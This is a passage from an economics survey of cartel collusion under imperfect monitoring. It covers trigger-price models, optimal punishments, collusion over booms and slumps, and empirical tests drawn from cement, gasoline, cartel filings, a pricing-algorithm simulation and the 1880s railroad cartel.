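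Some pairs could also chat between the two periods, and they colluded more than pairs in any other version of the experiment. In theory, chat should have ended collusion, because a pair that can talk should agree on 120 each whatever happened before. Pairs did often soften the punishment, as the theory predicts, but players who had been honest also used the chat to reproach those who had cheated them, and the reproach itself seems to have worked as a punishment.

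Collusion can therefore sometimes survive renegotiation, but this result does little to show that the trigger-price agreement would, because the subjects knew who had cheated. After a slump in Green and Porter's model, the firms have no one to blame, and they could replace the price war only with another penalty triggered by a low price.

### Could the agreement be tacit?

The firms have to settle on their outputs, a trigger price and the length of a price war, and they all have to start and end the war together. Green and Porter thought it logically possible for firms to do this without discussing it, but considered it more natural to assume an explicit agreement. Farrell likewise argues that firms need careful coordination when they deliberately use trigger strategies to discipline each other.

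Cooper and Kühn's subjects found the coordination difficult even in a game with two periods and three prices. When they could send only messages from a limited menu, which included threats of punishment, collusion still collapsed because they failed to threaten punishments harsh enough to make cheating unprofitable. Subjects who could write freely before the game did much better. Sending a credible threat reduced a player's own probability of cheating by an estimated 40 percent, and receiving one reduced it by 26 percent. Promises to behave honestly also helped, but less than half as much as sending a credible threat.

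People do seem to manage the simplest part of the scheme, responding to a bad signal. Aoyagi and Fréchette (2009), in *Collusion as public monitoring becomes noisy*, ran a repeated prisoner's dilemma in which subjects saw a noisy public signal of past conduct. Among strategies that use thresholds to switch between cooperation and punishment, the one that best fitted the subjects' behaviour compared only the latest signal with a single threshold, which is close to a trigger price. As expected, subjects earned less as the signal became noisier. But when it was very noisy, they earned more than the theoretical maximum, so they cannot simply have been playing the best equilibrium the theory allows.

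A later experiment, reported in *The Impact of Monitoring in Infinitely Repeated Games* (Aoyagi, Bhaskar and Fréchette, 2019), compared perfect monitoring with noisy public and noisy private signals. Subjects cooperated under all three. Their strategies were more complex and more lenient when signals were noisy, which reduced the harm done by the noise. Green and Porter's firms are not lenient in this sense, because a single low price always starts a war.

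Firms that never talk to each other may therefore settle for a simpler and less profitable form of collusion. In Harrington's (2011) model, firms all understand that they should at least match a price increase, but they have no shared understanding of who should lead or what price to aim for. Prices eventually settle below those in the best collusive equilibrium. This makes Green and Porter's model more plausible for cartels that meet than for firms that only watch each other.

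### What a price war indicates

Suppose an industry's price drops sharply, stays low for a while and then jumps back, with no obvious change in costs or demand. Economists had usually explained this by saying that either the established firms were trying to drive out a newcomer, or a cartel had broken down and later re-formed. Both explanations make collusion in the industry look fragile. Some people therefore argued that the government need not intervene in such markets, since competition was already defeating the cartels.

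In Green and Porter's model, price wars are a sign that collusion is working. Demand may recover in the next period, but the firms keep producing more, so the price stays low until the war ends. These wars recur for as long as the agreement lasts and would stop if the firms stopped colluding.

Green and Porter imagine a trade association that sends its members price data every week. The price has a 2.5 percent chance of falling below the trigger in any normal week, and a price war lasts ten weeks. Normal spells then last 40 weeks on average, so there is about one war a year, and the industry spends a fifth of its time at war. An antitrust authority that sampled only the ten weeks of a war might conclude that the industry was competitive. An economist with the whole record could compare the high prices with the low ones and estimate the trigger price and the length of the wars.

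But not every price war is of this kind. Levenstein and Suslow (2006) found that price wars often come from bargaining problems, when conditions change and cartel members cannot agree on how to adjust their arrangement. Such a war is a breakdown of the arrangement, even if the cartel recovers from it.

Some cartels also deal with suspicion without a price war. Genesove and Mullin (2001), in *Rules, Communication and Collusion*, studied detailed notes on the weekly meetings of the Sugar Institute, an association of American sugar refiners. Members sometimes cheated, which does not happen in Green and Porter's model, and the others retaliated only to a limited extent. The refiners used their meetings to establish whether someone had cheated and to make sure no one mistook an innocent action for cheating. They had also standardized their business practices to make price cuts easier to see. They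 therefore had more information than Green and Porter's firms, which have only the price to go on, and this may be why they could do without regular price wars.

To tell the two kinds of price war apart, one has to look at how they begin and end. A Green–Porter war should follow an unexpectedly low price, without any firm cheating, and the firms should return to the old terms afterwards. A war over how to divide the market should follow a lasting change, such as the arrival of a new competitor, and end with a new division of sales.

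## How long to punish, how harshly, and whom

In Green and Porter's agreement, any price below the trigger starts a price war in which every firm produces its Cournot output for a set time. Green and Porter chose these terms for simplicity. Manea (2016) notes in the MIT lecture slides *Repeated Games* that they did not identify the best possible agreement, and that firms can punish each other more harshly than by producing Cournot output.

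### Only the promised value matters

In the example of the two price-setting firms with no buyers in one period out of ten and a discount factor of 0.9, a two-period price war costs each firm about 66 in present value. A loss of 50 would be enough to deter undercutting, so after every slump each firm loses about 16 more than deterrence requires.

The firms could instead hold a public lottery after each slump, with a 73 percent chance of a two-period price war. The expected loss is then exactly 50, and the value of the agreement rises from 384 to 400. A lottery with a 14 percent chance of a permanent war would also make the agreement worth 400. The two punishments are equivalent because a firm deciding whether to undercut considers only its expected earnings after each signal, and these are the same under both.

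Abreu, Pearce and Stacchetti (1986), in *Optimal cartel equilibria with imperfect monitoring*, used this idea to reduce the repeated game to a family of one-period games. In each game, the firms choose their outputs, and each possible market price is assigned a promised value, the present value of a firm's profits from the next period on. This must be the value of some equilibrium, since otherwise the firms would not carry out the promise.

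The same three economists generalized the method in 1990. They called a set of values self-generating if firms can deliver each value in it through some choice of output today and promises of future values from the same set, with no firm wanting to deviate. Manea proves that every value in a bounded self-generating set is an equilibrium value. To find all the equilibrium values, one can start with every feasible value and repeatedly remove those that no promises from the remaining set can support. The equilibrium values are those never removed.

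In the 1986 paper, the best symmetric agreement, in which all firms always behave alike, has only two levels of output and two sets of prices. Firms restrict output in one regime and fight a price war in the other, and the latest price determines which regime comes next. The promised value is always either the best or the worst that a symmetric equilibrium can provide.

### Which prices should start a war

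The firms never need an intermediate punishment because some prices are better evidence of cheating than others. A price's likelihood ratio is its likelihood when a firm has cheated divided by its likelihood when none has. In the duopoly, suppose one firm secretly produces 3.5 units instead of 3. This makes a price of 6, the average under the agreement, less likely, so its ratio is 0.7. The ratio rises to 3.6 at a price of 4.8 and to 6 at a price of 4.2.

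A price war that follows a price of 4.2 therefore deters more cheating, relative to how often it punishes honest firms, than one that follows a price of 4.8. The firms should use the harshest available punishment after the most suspicious prices, and extend it to less suspicious ones only as far as they need to deter cheating. A mild punishment for a slightly low price would be wasteful, because honest firms would suffer it often.

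As before, a war must cost each firm 3/φ′ to hold its output to 3 units, where φ′ is the increase in the chance of war, φ, for each extra unit of output. False alarms therefore cost each firm 3φ/φ′ per normal period on average. The following figures use the same discount factor (0.99) and demand shocks as before.

| Trigger price | Chance of war in a normal period | Loss needed to deter cheating | Cournot war that imposes it | Discounted average profit |
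|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.8 | 2.3% | 42 | 51 periods | 17.05 |
| 4.56 | 0.8% | 106 | 285 periods | 17.13 |
| 4.2 | 0.13% | 580 | None | 17.22 |

With a trigger of 4.56 instead of 4.8, the firms would spend more of their time in price wars in the long run. But the first war would come after about 122 periods on average instead of 44, and the firms discount what happens after that.

With a trigger of 4.2, even a permanent return to Cournot output costs a firm only about 120. To impose a loss of 580, the firms have to produce much more than the Cournot output. If each produces 5.5 units, the price averages 1 and each earns 5.5 per period, compared with 16 at the Cournot outcome. Each could then earn 10.6 by cutting back to 3.25 units, so the firms also need an incentive to keep output high. They can agree, for example, to end the war with a probability of about 1 percent after any period in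 which the price is below 1.2, and to continue it otherwise. Sannikov and Skrzypacz (2007), in *Impossibility of Collusion under Imperfect Monitoring with Flexible Production*, describe a similar war in the best symmetric agreement, where firms overproduce heavily because very low prices make a return to collusion more likely.

A very low price can be weaker evidence of cheating than a somewhat higher one. Suppose a large buyer sometimes shuts its plant, and the price then falls to somewhere between 1 and 3. A price of 2 may be about as likely whether or not a firm has cheated, so the firms should not start a price war over it, even though they would after a price of 4. The 1986 result allows for this because it divides prices into two sets without requiring a single trigger price.

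### Taking profit from one firm and giving it to another

Better tests make wars rarer, but every war still hurts all the firms. If the evidence implicated firm A, the duopolists could punish it without a war. For the next few periods, A would produce 2 units and B would produce 4. The price would stay at 6, with A earning 12 and B earning 24, so their joint profit would still be 36. A false alarm would then transfer 6 in profit from A to B each period. If false alarms hit both firms equally often, each would average 18.

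However, the firms would have to keep watching A, because it could earn 16 instead of 12 by going back to 4 units. That gain of 4 is larger than the 2.25 from cheating on the original agreement.

Athey and Bagwell (2004), in *Collusion with Persistent Cost Shocks*, use future market share in this way to solve a different problem. The firms in their model see each other's prices but not each other's costs, and they want the lowest-cost firm to make most of the sales. In one scheme, a firm that announces low costs in an odd period gets a large market share in that period and a reduced share in the next even period. The reduction is just large enough that a high-cost firm gains nothing by lying.

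Shifting profit works only if the firms know whom to take it from. *An Example of a Repeated Partnership Game with Discounting* (Radner, Myerson and Maskin, 1986) showed how much can be lost when they don't. Two partners each choose how much effort to put into a venture, without seeing the other's choice. The probability of success is the sum of their efforts, capped at 1. Success is worth 1 to each partner, and a partner's effort a lowers that partner's own payoff by qa². The figures below are for q = 2.8.

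If the partners play only once, each chooses an effort of 0.18 and earns 0.268 on average. Both would do best at an effort of 0.36 each, which gives a 71 percent chance of success and an average payoff of 0.357. But at that level, a little more effort costs a partner twice what that partner directly gains from it. To keep both working that hard, a failure has to reduce each partner's future profit by an amount worth 1 today. The venture fails 29 percent of the time even when both work as agreed, so the expected punishment is 0.286 per period. That leaves each partner only 0.071, much less than the 0.268 they would earn without cooperating.

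The discount factor does not appear in this calculation. Patient partners care more about a given punishment, so they can make it milder, but the present value of their loss must stay the same.

The partners do best to work harder than is efficient. If each chooses an effort of 0.5, success is certain and each earns 0.30. A failure then means that someone shirked, so they can threaten to stop cooperating forever after a failure without risking punishment when no one shirked. Radner and colleagues proved that no equilibrium gives the partners an average payoff above 0.30, however patient they are, as long as they discount the future at all. When q is between about 2.79 and 3, this limit is below the average payoff from every efficient division of effort, including the unequal ones.

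Their explanation is that partners who cannot observe each other must be rewarded after success as well as punished after failure. If both might need a reward at the same time, their usual joint payoff must be below the maximum to leave room for the reward. If only one partner's effort is hidden, the other partner can provide the reward.

### Whether a market price can show who cheated

Under a folk theorem, patient players can sustain almost any outcome that gives each of them more than they could guarantee themselves. Fudenberg, Levine and Maskin (1994), in *The Folk Theorem with Imperfect Public Information*, proved one for players who see only a noisy public signal. Its central condition is that, for some combinations of actions, no deviation by one player produces the same distribution of signals as a deviation by another. The players can then tell statistically who deviated and shift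 future profit from that player to the others. Songzi Du later found a mistake in the proof of one lemma, but the lemma is correct, and the paper's *Erratum* gives a valid proof.

In the duopoly, the average price falls from 6 to 5.5 if either firm produces 3.5 units instead of 3. The distribution of prices is the same whichever firm overproduces, so the firms can't work out from prices which of them cheated, however much data they have. Suppose they agree that firm A will give up some profit to firm B after a low price. This discourages A from overproducing, but B now gains from a low price and has an extra reason to overproduce. A transfer strengthens one firm's incentive to restrain output only by weakening the other's, so restraining both requires a punishment that reduces their joint profit.

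A single price therefore fails the condition at the collusive outputs, but the theorem needs the condition to hold only at some outputs. Suppose each firm's plant can produce only 3 or 4 units. When A is supposed to produce 3 and B 4, only A can produce more than its share, so an unusually low price is evidence that A did. The firms can take turns producing 4 units, earning 20 in those periods and 15 in the others, and after a low price they can give B more of the later turns. If they are patient enough, each can average 17.5, and false alarms don't reduce their combined profit.

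Some of the loss in Green and Porter's model thus comes from treating all the firms alike. Taking turns does not help if firms can vary their output freely, because either firm can then produce a little more at any time. Sannikov and Skrzypacz argue that transfers interfere with each other because output can vary continuously but there is only one price. The partnership has the same problem because it has many possible levels of effort but only two outcomes.

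More informative signals can reveal whom to punish. If A and B sell different brands, extra output by A may reduce the price of A's brand more than that of B's. Demougin and Fishman, in *Efficient budget balancing cartel equilibria with imperfect monitoring*, add different products and side payments to the Green–Porter setting. They show that, under a technical assumption, side payments that add up to zero can achieve the efficient outcome.

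### How patient the firms have to be

The method of promised values works for any discount factor. Manea shows that if the firms can use public lotteries, any average per-period value they can achieve in equilibrium remains achievable when they are more patient. But greater patience does not always bring firms closer to full collusion. In the price-setting example, each firm earns 40 per period under the best symmetric agreement at every discount factor above 0.56, compared with 45 under perfect monitoring.

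The limit arises because a period without sales is only ten times as likely after cheating as without it. Patience helps more when the evidence of cheating can be stronger. Sannikov and Skrzypacz assume that normally distributed noise is added to the price, so a low enough price is almost conclusive evidence of cheating. With periods of fixed length, symmetric punishments can then bring very patient firms close to full collusion, because the firms can reserve very harsh price wars for very low prices, which are rare.

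The 1994 folk theorem concerns discount factors close to 1, and how close they must be depends on the number of players and the quality of the signal, which the theorem holds fixed. In *Monitoring versus Discounting in Repeated Games*, Sugaya and Wolitzky (2023) derive a limit on the strength of players' incentives that depends jointly on patience and the precision of monitoring. In *Repeated Games with Many Players* (2026), they also vary the number of players and compare collective with targeted punishment.

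Suppose an honest member of a group has a bad month one time in ten, and a cheat nine times in ten. If a group of 100 punishes everyone whenever more than 16 members have a bad month, it raises a false alarm about 2 percent of the time. A single cheat makes punishment about 1.4 percentage points more likely. In a group of 10,000 with the same rate of false alarms, a single cheat makes it only about 0.14 points more likely. A large group can make one member's cheating matter only by punishing after extremely rare outcomes, and the punishment then has to be enormous. Sugaya and Wolitzky show that 1/(1 − δ), which measures how much the future counts, has to grow almost exponentially with the size of the group.

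Targeted punishment requires much less patience. If the group audits a fixed share of its members at random each period, it is enough for 1/(1 − δ) to grow somewhat faster than the logarithm of the group's size. But if the members see only a market price, 1/(1 − δ) has to grow at least in proportion to the group's size, even under the best possible scheme, because one price carries no more information when there are more members. Both results assume some independent noise in what each member does.

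Their example of a large cartel is the Federation of Quebec Maple Syrup Producers, which has government approval and more than 7,000 members, and accounts for over 90 percent of Canadian production. It monitors members' sales, and those who break the rules may face fines, searches of their sugar shacks and the loss of their syrup. Fear of a price war does not appear to be why individual producers follow the rules.

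Very patient players may also need to know exactly how patient the others are. Some equilibria require players to choose at random between actions, which they will do only if the actions are worth exactly the same to them. A small change in the discount factor can break that equality. *Blackwell Equilibria in Repeated Games* (2025) studies equilibria that are robust to such changes, and finds that requiring robustness rules out relatively more as monitoring gets worse, because random choices then matter more.

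A discount factor can be close to 1 because firms care about the distant future or because they can change their output every few hours. In the second case, each period also provides less information, so a result about patient firms may not apply to firms that react quickly.

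## Whether collusion weakens in booms or in slumps

Economists have long associated price wars with slumps. F. M. Scherer wrote in 1980 that price cutting is most widespread when business turns really bad. Bernhardt and Rastad (2014), in *Country Cartels*, cite a survey of 113 experts, most of whom also thought price wars are more likely when demand is low. Rotemberg and Saloner (1986), in *A Supergame-Theoretic Model of Price Wars during Booms*, argued instead that colluding firms often have more trouble keeping prices up when demand is high.

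The apparent contradiction with Green and Porter, in whose model a fall in demand can start a price war, comes from a difference in what the firms can see. Green and Porter's firms see neither demand nor each other's output. Rotemberg and Saloner's firms know how strong demand is before they set their prices, and they see all their rivals' prices afterwards. They have perfect monitoring, as in Friedman's duopoly, so they never mistake weak demand for cheating and never have to punish anyone.

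In this model, the firms agree in advance to charge less when demand is high, because they know that a higher price would tempt one of them to cheat. A "price war" in a boom is therefore an adjustment to demand rather than a breakdown of the agreement.

Both models could be right about the same industry. A drop in demand that firms can't see might start a punishment, while a boom that they all see might make them lower the agreed price. Rotemberg and Saloner considered combining the two models, for example to find out whether punishments are more likely when everyone expects strong demand, but thought the problem too hard to solve.

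### Why a boom makes cheating more tempting

Suppose N firms set prices for an identical product, which they all make at the same constant unit cost. At the agreed price each earns π. A firm that slightly undercuts the others earns almost Nπ, so it gains (N − 1)π. Permanent price competition follows, and the cheat loses its share of all future collusive profits, which has a present value of K. Rotemberg and Saloner (1984), in *A Supergame-Theoretic Model of Business Cycles and Price Wars During Booms*, a working-paper version of the article, derive the incentive constraint

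(N − 1)π ≤ K

The left side rises with current demand, while the right side stays the same because the model assumes that demand is independent across periods, so a boom today does not make a boom tomorrow more likely. In a strong enough boom, the firms cannot sustain the monopoly price and must lower their price until π is no more than K/(N − 1).

For example, suppose two firms face a slump or a boom with equal probability in each period. Their joint monopoly profit is 10 in a slump and 30 in a boom, and the discount factor is 0.55, so a profit of 1 in every future period is worth 0.55/0.45, or about 1.22, today. If they charged the monopoly price in both states, each firm would earn 15 in a boom and could gain another 15 by undercutting. The firm that undercut would lose an average of 10 per period from then on, but that loss is worth only 12.2 today, so it would cheat. In a slump it would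 gain only 5 by cheating, so the same loss would deter it.

The firms can therefore keep the monopoly price in slumps but have to charge less in booms. If B is their joint profit in a boom, each firm earns B/2 in a boom and 5 in a slump, and the constraint in a boom is

B/2 ≤ 1.22 × (5 + B/2)/2

The highest B that satisfies this condition is about 15.7, just over half the 30 a monopolist would earn. The cut has to be this large because lower profits in future booms also reduce what a firm would lose by cheating.

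The firms can earn the full 30 in a boom only if 15 ≤ 10δ/(1 − δ), which requires a discount factor δ of at least 0.6. At 0.5, they can earn only 10 in a boom, the same as in a slump, and below 0.5 they cannot collude at all.

If production costs nothing and each buyer will pay up to 1 for a single unit, a monopolist would charge 1 both in a slump with ten buyers and in a boom with 30. The two firms charge 1 in the slump but about 0.52 in the boom. They still earn more in the boom because they sell three times as much.

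Rotemberg and Saloner also considered a simpler agreement in which firms charge either the monopoly price or the competitive one. The firms would stop colluding in booms, and the lost profits might make collusion impossible in slumps too. In the example, each firm would expect to earn an average of 2.5 per period in future. That is worth 3.1 today, which is less than the 5 it could gain by cheating in a slump. If booms came only once in ten periods, the expected future profit would be worth 5.5, so the firms could collude in the other nine.

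The results are weaker when firms choose quantities. In the duopoly where the price is 12 minus total output, the gain from cheating on the monopoly output is 2.25, and it rises to 4 if strong demand raises the 12 to 16. But the price need not fall in a boom. If the 12 is replaced by 8 or 16 with equal probability, and the discount factor is 0.4, the firms can hold the price at the monopoly level of 4 in a slump. In a boom they can hold it at only about 6.8, below the monopoly price of 8. They collude less successfully in the boom, even though the price is higher. As Bernhardt and Rastad point out, higher profit margins in booms therefore don't show that collusion is easier in booms.

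### When today's demand predicts tomorrow's

Real booms and slumps usually last for more than one period, so current demand helps predict future demand. Haltiwanger and Harrington (1991) allowed for this in *The Impact of Cyclical Demand Movements on Collusive Behavior*. As Fabra (2003) describes their model in *Collusion with Capacity Constraints over the Business Cycle*, demand rises and falls in a regular cycle that the firms can foresee. The gain from cheating is still largest when demand is highest, but a firm loses more from a price war when demand is about to rise than when it is about to fall.

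Suppose the joint monopoly profit of two price-setting firms cycles through 10, 20, 30 and 20. For each period, the last column below gives the lowest discount factor at which neither firm would undercut the monopoly price, if both expected to charge it in all other periods.

| Stage of the cycle | Profit now | Profit next period | Discount factor needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trough | 10 | 20 | 0.31 |
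| Rising | 20 | 30 | 0.45 |
| Peak | 30 | 20 | 0.62 |
| Falling | 20 | 10 | 0.55 |

Cheating gains a firm the same amount in both periods with a profit of 20, but the firms have to be more patient to sustain collusion when demand is falling. Haltiwanger and Harrington accordingly found that, at the same level of demand, the collusive price is lower when demand is falling than when it is rising.

They concluded that firms find it hardest to collude in recessions. In the table, collusion is hardest at the peak, which Fabra counts as part of the recession because demand falls from there. If profits were instead 10, 20, 30 and 28 before demand collapsed, collusion would be hardest in the period with a profit of 28. Fabra also notes that in Rotemberg and Saloner's model, firms expect demand to fall during a boom, since the next period will probably be closer to average. The two theories are therefore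 closer than their conclusions about booms and recessions suggest.

Collusion in a boom is easier if the boom is likely to continue. In the example with profits of 10 and 30, suppose that each state has a 90 percent chance of lasting into the next period. In a boom, a cheat still gains 15, but the future profit it expects to lose is now worth 16.1 instead of 12.2. Firms with a discount factor of 0.55 can then charge the monopoly price in both states. Cheating is still closer to being worthwhile in a boom than in a slump, where it would gain a firm 5 and cost it 8.3. Kandori showed in 1991 that Rotemberg and Saloner's result can still hold when demand is correlated in this way. Bernhardt and Rastad explain that current demand affects the gain from cheating more than it affects the value of future collusion.

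Rotemberg and Saloner's result can reverse when booms and recessions are periods of fast and slow growth, as in *Collusion Over the Business Cycle* (Bagwell and Staiger, 1997). If fast growth tends to continue, firms in a boom expect future profits to be large compared with today's, so they have more to lose by cheating. The most collusive prices in the model then tend to be higher in booms, though they may also stay the same. If fast growth tends to be followed by slow growth, prices tend to be lower in booms. Bagwell and Staiger interpreted Rotemberg and Saloner's result as a response to temporary changes in demand. On this view, firms might cut prices in a month of unusually heavy orders but not during a long expansion.

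### When firms run out of capacity

Rotemberg and Saloner's strongest result also assumes that a firm can serve the whole market as soon as it undercuts its rivals. In a boom, the firm may not have the capacity.

Suppose that neither firm can serve more than 16 buyers in the example with ten buyers in a slump and 30 in a boom, each state again being equally likely whatever happened before. In a boom each firm already serves 15 at the monopoly price, so a firm that cheats can add only one customer. In a slump it can still take all ten, a gain of five. Limited capacity also weakens the punishment in booms. Even if its rival sold at cost, a firm could charge 1 to the 14 buyers the rival couldn't serve, and would earn 14 instead of 15.

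With a discount factor of 0.55, the firms can now easily sustain the monopoly price in a boom. In a slump they can't, because cheating would gain a firm 5 and the expected punishment would cost it only 3.7. The following table compares the highest prices they can sustain under the three sets of assumptions.

| Assumptions | Price in a slump | Price in a boom |
|---|---|---|
| Demand independent over time, ample capacity | 1 | 0.52 |
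| Each state lasts with 90% probability, ample capacity | 1 | 1 |
| Demand independent over time, capacity for 16 buyers each | 0.31 | 1 |

Staiger and Wolak (1992), in *Collusive Pricing with Capacity Constraints in the Presence of Demand Uncertainty*, modelled capacity limits more fully and found support for the conventional view that low demand undermines collusion by leaving firms with spare capacity. With a little spare capacity, firms may all cut prices by the same amount and keep stable market shares, but with a lot, they may undercut each other, making their shares unstable.

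Fabra added capacity limits to Haltiwanger and Harrington's model of the demand cycle. With ample capacity, collusion is hardest at or after the peak, as in their model. With tight capacity, it is hardest at the trough or while demand is rising, because the firms will soon have too little spare capacity to punish a cheat effectively. In one of Fabra's simulations, the monopoly output varied between 80 and 100 units over the cycle. The hardest period for collusion moved from the rising phase to the peak or later when each firm's capacity exceeded about 45 units.

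Collusion can also be difficult both when demand is very low and when it is very high. Bernhardt and Rastad consider cartels of countries, such as OPEC, the oil exporters' organization, whose governments need revenue to support their citizens. If the members are risk averse and have fixed costs, they are tempted to cheat when demand is very low because extra money is especially valuable to them. When demand is very high, they are tempted because they have more to gain. Bernhardt and Rastad note that OPEC's two largest production wars, in 1986 and 1997, came when demand was extremely low.

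### Cement and cars

Scherer had named cement as an industry whose cartel repeatedly broke up in recessions. Rotemberg and Saloner checked this with annual data for 1947–1981. They found that when gross national product grew 1 percentage point faster, the price of cement relative to other prices grew between 0.4 and 0.9 points more slowly, depending on the price index. The relative price rose in the recession year of 1954 and fell in the boom year of 1955.

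This is evidence against the view that cement prices usually collapse in recessions, but it is weaker evidence that firms cut prices to prevent cheating. The regressions include neither costs nor capacity. If cement prices are slow to change, cement will also become relatively cheap whenever other prices rise quickly. The study also uses annual averages, which could hide short price wars after unexpected falls in demand.

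Rotemberg and Saloner's evidence on cars comes from Timothy Bresnahan, who compared models of competition and collusion for 1954, 1955 and 1956. The collusive model fitted 1954 and 1956, but the competitive model fitted 1955, when car production rose by 45 percent and GNP by 7 percent. This matches the simpler version of their theory, in which firms either collude fully or compete. Unusually low demand for cars does not easily explain the competition in 1955. But this is only one boom in one industry, and a dispute over market shares could have broken out that year for other reasons.

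Rotemberg and Saloner also looked at 20 broad manufacturing industries between 1947 and 1978. If firms reduce their prices in booms, hourly wages should rise relative to the price of the product when employment is high. This relative wage and employment moved together in seven of the ten more concentrated industries but in only three of the ten less concentrated ones. The difference is suggestive, although tobacco and paper, two of the most concentrated industries, went strongly against the pattern. Changes in technology could also raise wages and employment together.

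### Prices and margins in manufacturing

In *Business Cycles and Oligopoly Supergames* (1986), Domowitz, Hubbard and Petersen tested both theories on a larger sample. From data on 312 American manufacturing industries between 1958 and 1981, they selected 57 concentrated ones that mainly supplied other producers. They considered 39 of these the most likely to be colluding, because their margins were above the average for such suppliers. A margin here is the share of sales revenue left after payroll and material costs.

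They first looked for sudden price collapses. If the demand for a product falls by 2 percent when its price rises by 1 percent, and the Herfindahl index is 0.3, a switch from monopoly to Cournot behaviour should lower the price by about 40 percent. Prices fell by 20 percent or more in a year, relative to prices in manufacturing as a whole, in only two of the 39 industries. In the four years when manufacturing was running below 80 percent of capacity, the largest relative fall in any industry was 13 percent.

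Domowitz and colleagues took this as evidence against Green and Porter, but the test would miss many of the wars that Green and Porter had in mind. A price that falls by 40 percent for ten weeks lowers the annual average by only about 8 percent. Domowitz and colleagues argued that such short wars would probably be too mild to deter cheating, but whether they are depends on how long a firm can cheat before the others react. A recession that everyone can see also differs from the unexpected falls in demand that start wars in Green and Porter's model. And if the firms never held prices far above the Cournot level, returning to it would lower prices only a little. Average margins in the 57 industries were closer to the Cournot prediction than to monopoly margins.

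The second test followed prices over the business cycle. When manufacturing used an extra 10 percent of its capacity, prices in the 39 high-margin industries rose about 1.3 percentage points more slowly, after allowing for changes in cost. In the 18 low-margin industries they rose about 1 point faster, although this estimate is imprecise. The difference is in the direction Rotemberg and Saloner predict.

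Margins, however, rose in booms in both groups, though by less in the high-margin industries. This doesn't refute Rotemberg and Saloner's theory, which predicts lower margins in strong booms if firms set prices and have constant costs. The measured margins use average costs, which can fall in a boom as a firm spreads its permanent staff over more output. Measured margins can therefore rise even if the price falls relative to the cost of producing one more unit. Firms that choose quantities could also have higher margins in a boom while colluding less.

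The price results do not confirm it either. Prices in the high-margin industries also adjusted more slowly from year to year, and Domowitz and colleagues thought this slow adjustment might matter more than the response to the business cycle.

### Gasoline prices and expected demand

Monthly gasoline prices allow a sharper test because researchers can compare markets with the same current demand but different prospects. Borenstein and Shepard (1996), in *Dynamic Pricing in Retail Gasoline Markets*, studied 43 cities over 72 months. Controlling for current demand and cost, they found that retail margins were higher when demand was likely to grow the following month. In an earlier version with 59 cities, Borenstein and Shepard (1993) estimated that a 10 percent increase in the next month's expected demand raised the current margin by about 3.7 percent, and that a 10 percent increase in the next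 month's wholesale price lowered it by the same proportion.

The incentive constraint predicts both effects. A station that expects good profits next month has more to lose by starting a price war now, and one that expects high costs has less. The results also do not fit an explanation based on inventories, which could otherwise link current prices to future conditions. This is the best evidence here for Haltiwanger and Harrington's prediction that the direction of demand matters. But the study compares periods with the same current demand, so it can't show whether high demand itself makes collusion harder. It also provides little evidence on Green and Porter's theory, because firms could predict the changes it uses.

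### Cartel records

Some researchers have studied the number of cartels instead of prices. Khan and Strathearn (2018), in *Collusion and Antitrust Filings over the Business Cycle*, used the U.S. Justice Department's antitrust filings from 1970 to 2016. After controlling for the department's monitoring and its leniency program, they found that filings rose by about 6 percent when corporate profits rose by 1 percent relative to national output. This fits their version of Haltiwanger and Harrington's model, in which cartels are more likely to form and less likely to collapse in an expansion. But a filing records when the government acted against a cartel, which may be years after the firms began colluding.

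Data on Finnish cartels avoid part of this problem because cartels were legal in Finland for much of the twentieth century. Hyytinen, Steen and Toivanen, in *Cartels Uncovered*, studied manufacturing from 1951 to 1990 with a statistical model that allows for uncertainty about whether an industry had a cartel in a given year. According to Khan and Strathearn, cartels were more likely both to form and to continue after unexpectedly strong economic growth. They also describe a study of European Union cartels in which both formation and breakup were more common in good times. Both studies therefore found that firms form more cartels when the economy is growing, but they differ on whether existing cartels are safer then. Neither result directly contradicts Rotemberg and Saloner, since firms in their model can stay in a cartel during a boom while charging less.

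### An experiment with pricing algorithms

In a simulation, the researcher knows the costs and the true state of demand, and can choose what each firm sees. Ye (2025), in *Algorithmic Collusion under Observed Demand Shocks*, had two copies of a simple learning program set prices against each other in Rotemberg and Saloner's market. Demand was high or low with equal probability in each period. Each program received the current state of demand and past prices as inputs, and learned from the profits that followed its choices.

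With a medium discount factor, the programs usually learned to charge less in booms than in slumps, as the theory predicts. Their boom prices came close to the competitive level, which is lower than the theory requires. With a high discount factor, they mostly charged the same price in both states and still earned more than competitive profits, whereas the best collusive agreement would have had higher prices in booms. After an undercut, prices stayed low for a long time and then quickly returned to their previous level.

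Ye then let only one of the programs observe demand. When that program lowered its price in a boom, the other could not distinguish the cut from cheating and responded with a price war. Prices ended up low in both booms and slumps. The adjustment that Rotemberg and Saloner describe therefore depends on every firm knowing that demand is high.

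## Testing the theories on the railroad cartel of the 1880s

Cartels usually keep their data secret, so economists can rarely use it to test theories of collusion. An exception is the Joint Executive Committee, an openly run cartel of American railroads that carried freight from Chicago to the Atlantic coast. Its weekly data from January 1880 to April 1886 show periods of low prices between periods of high prices. Economists have used the data to test both Green and Porter's theory, in which price wars break out even though no firm has cheated, and Rotemberg and Saloner's, in which collusion is harder to sustain in booms.

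### A cartel that published its accounts

Railroads competed to carry Midwestern grain from Chicago, bound for East Coast cities and Europe. They struggled to keep rates high enough to recover the fixed cost of their tracks, as Ellison (2022) explains in the lecture slides *Dynamic Competition*. Three railroads started the cartel and hired Albert Fink, a well-known cartel consultant, to organize it.

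The committee set an official rate and allotted each railroad a share of the traffic, with clearing arrangements for those that carried more or less than their share. Mariuzzo and Walsh write in *Deterministic Demand Cycles in Cartel Price Data* that every member knew each railroad's tonnage and how far it was from its allotment. The *Railway Review* and the *Chicago Tribune* printed these figures every week.

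The members could be this open because few laws restricted them. Congress passed the Interstate Commerce Act, which regulated railroads, only in 1887, and its antitrust act in 1890. But the railroads could not enforce their agreement in court.

Most of the cartel's freight was grain. In an average week it carried about 25,000 tons of grain at an official rate of 24.6 cents per 100 pounds, according to *Commodity Market Dynamics and the Joint Executive Committee, 1880–1886* (Mariuzzo and Walsh, 2013). The rate ranged from 12.5 to 40 cents. The Grand Trunk Railway joined the cartel in July 1880, and the Chicago and Atlantic joined in mid-1883 and left in March 1886.

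The cartel's main competitors were ships. Grain could travel across the Great Lakes to Buffalo and then along the Erie Canal to New York. The trip took about three weeks and cost around 15 cents per 100 pounds. The railroads took only three days, but about 95 percent of corn went by lake during the shipping season. Ice closed this route from November to late April.

These records suit the theory well. The railroads offered much the same service, the ice changed demand independently of the cartel, and the figures cover both high and low prices. But the cartel differs in one respect from Green and Porter's model, in which firms see only a market price. The railroads also saw each other's tonnage, though not secret discounts to shippers, so they were closer to the firms in Harrington and Skrzypacz's model.

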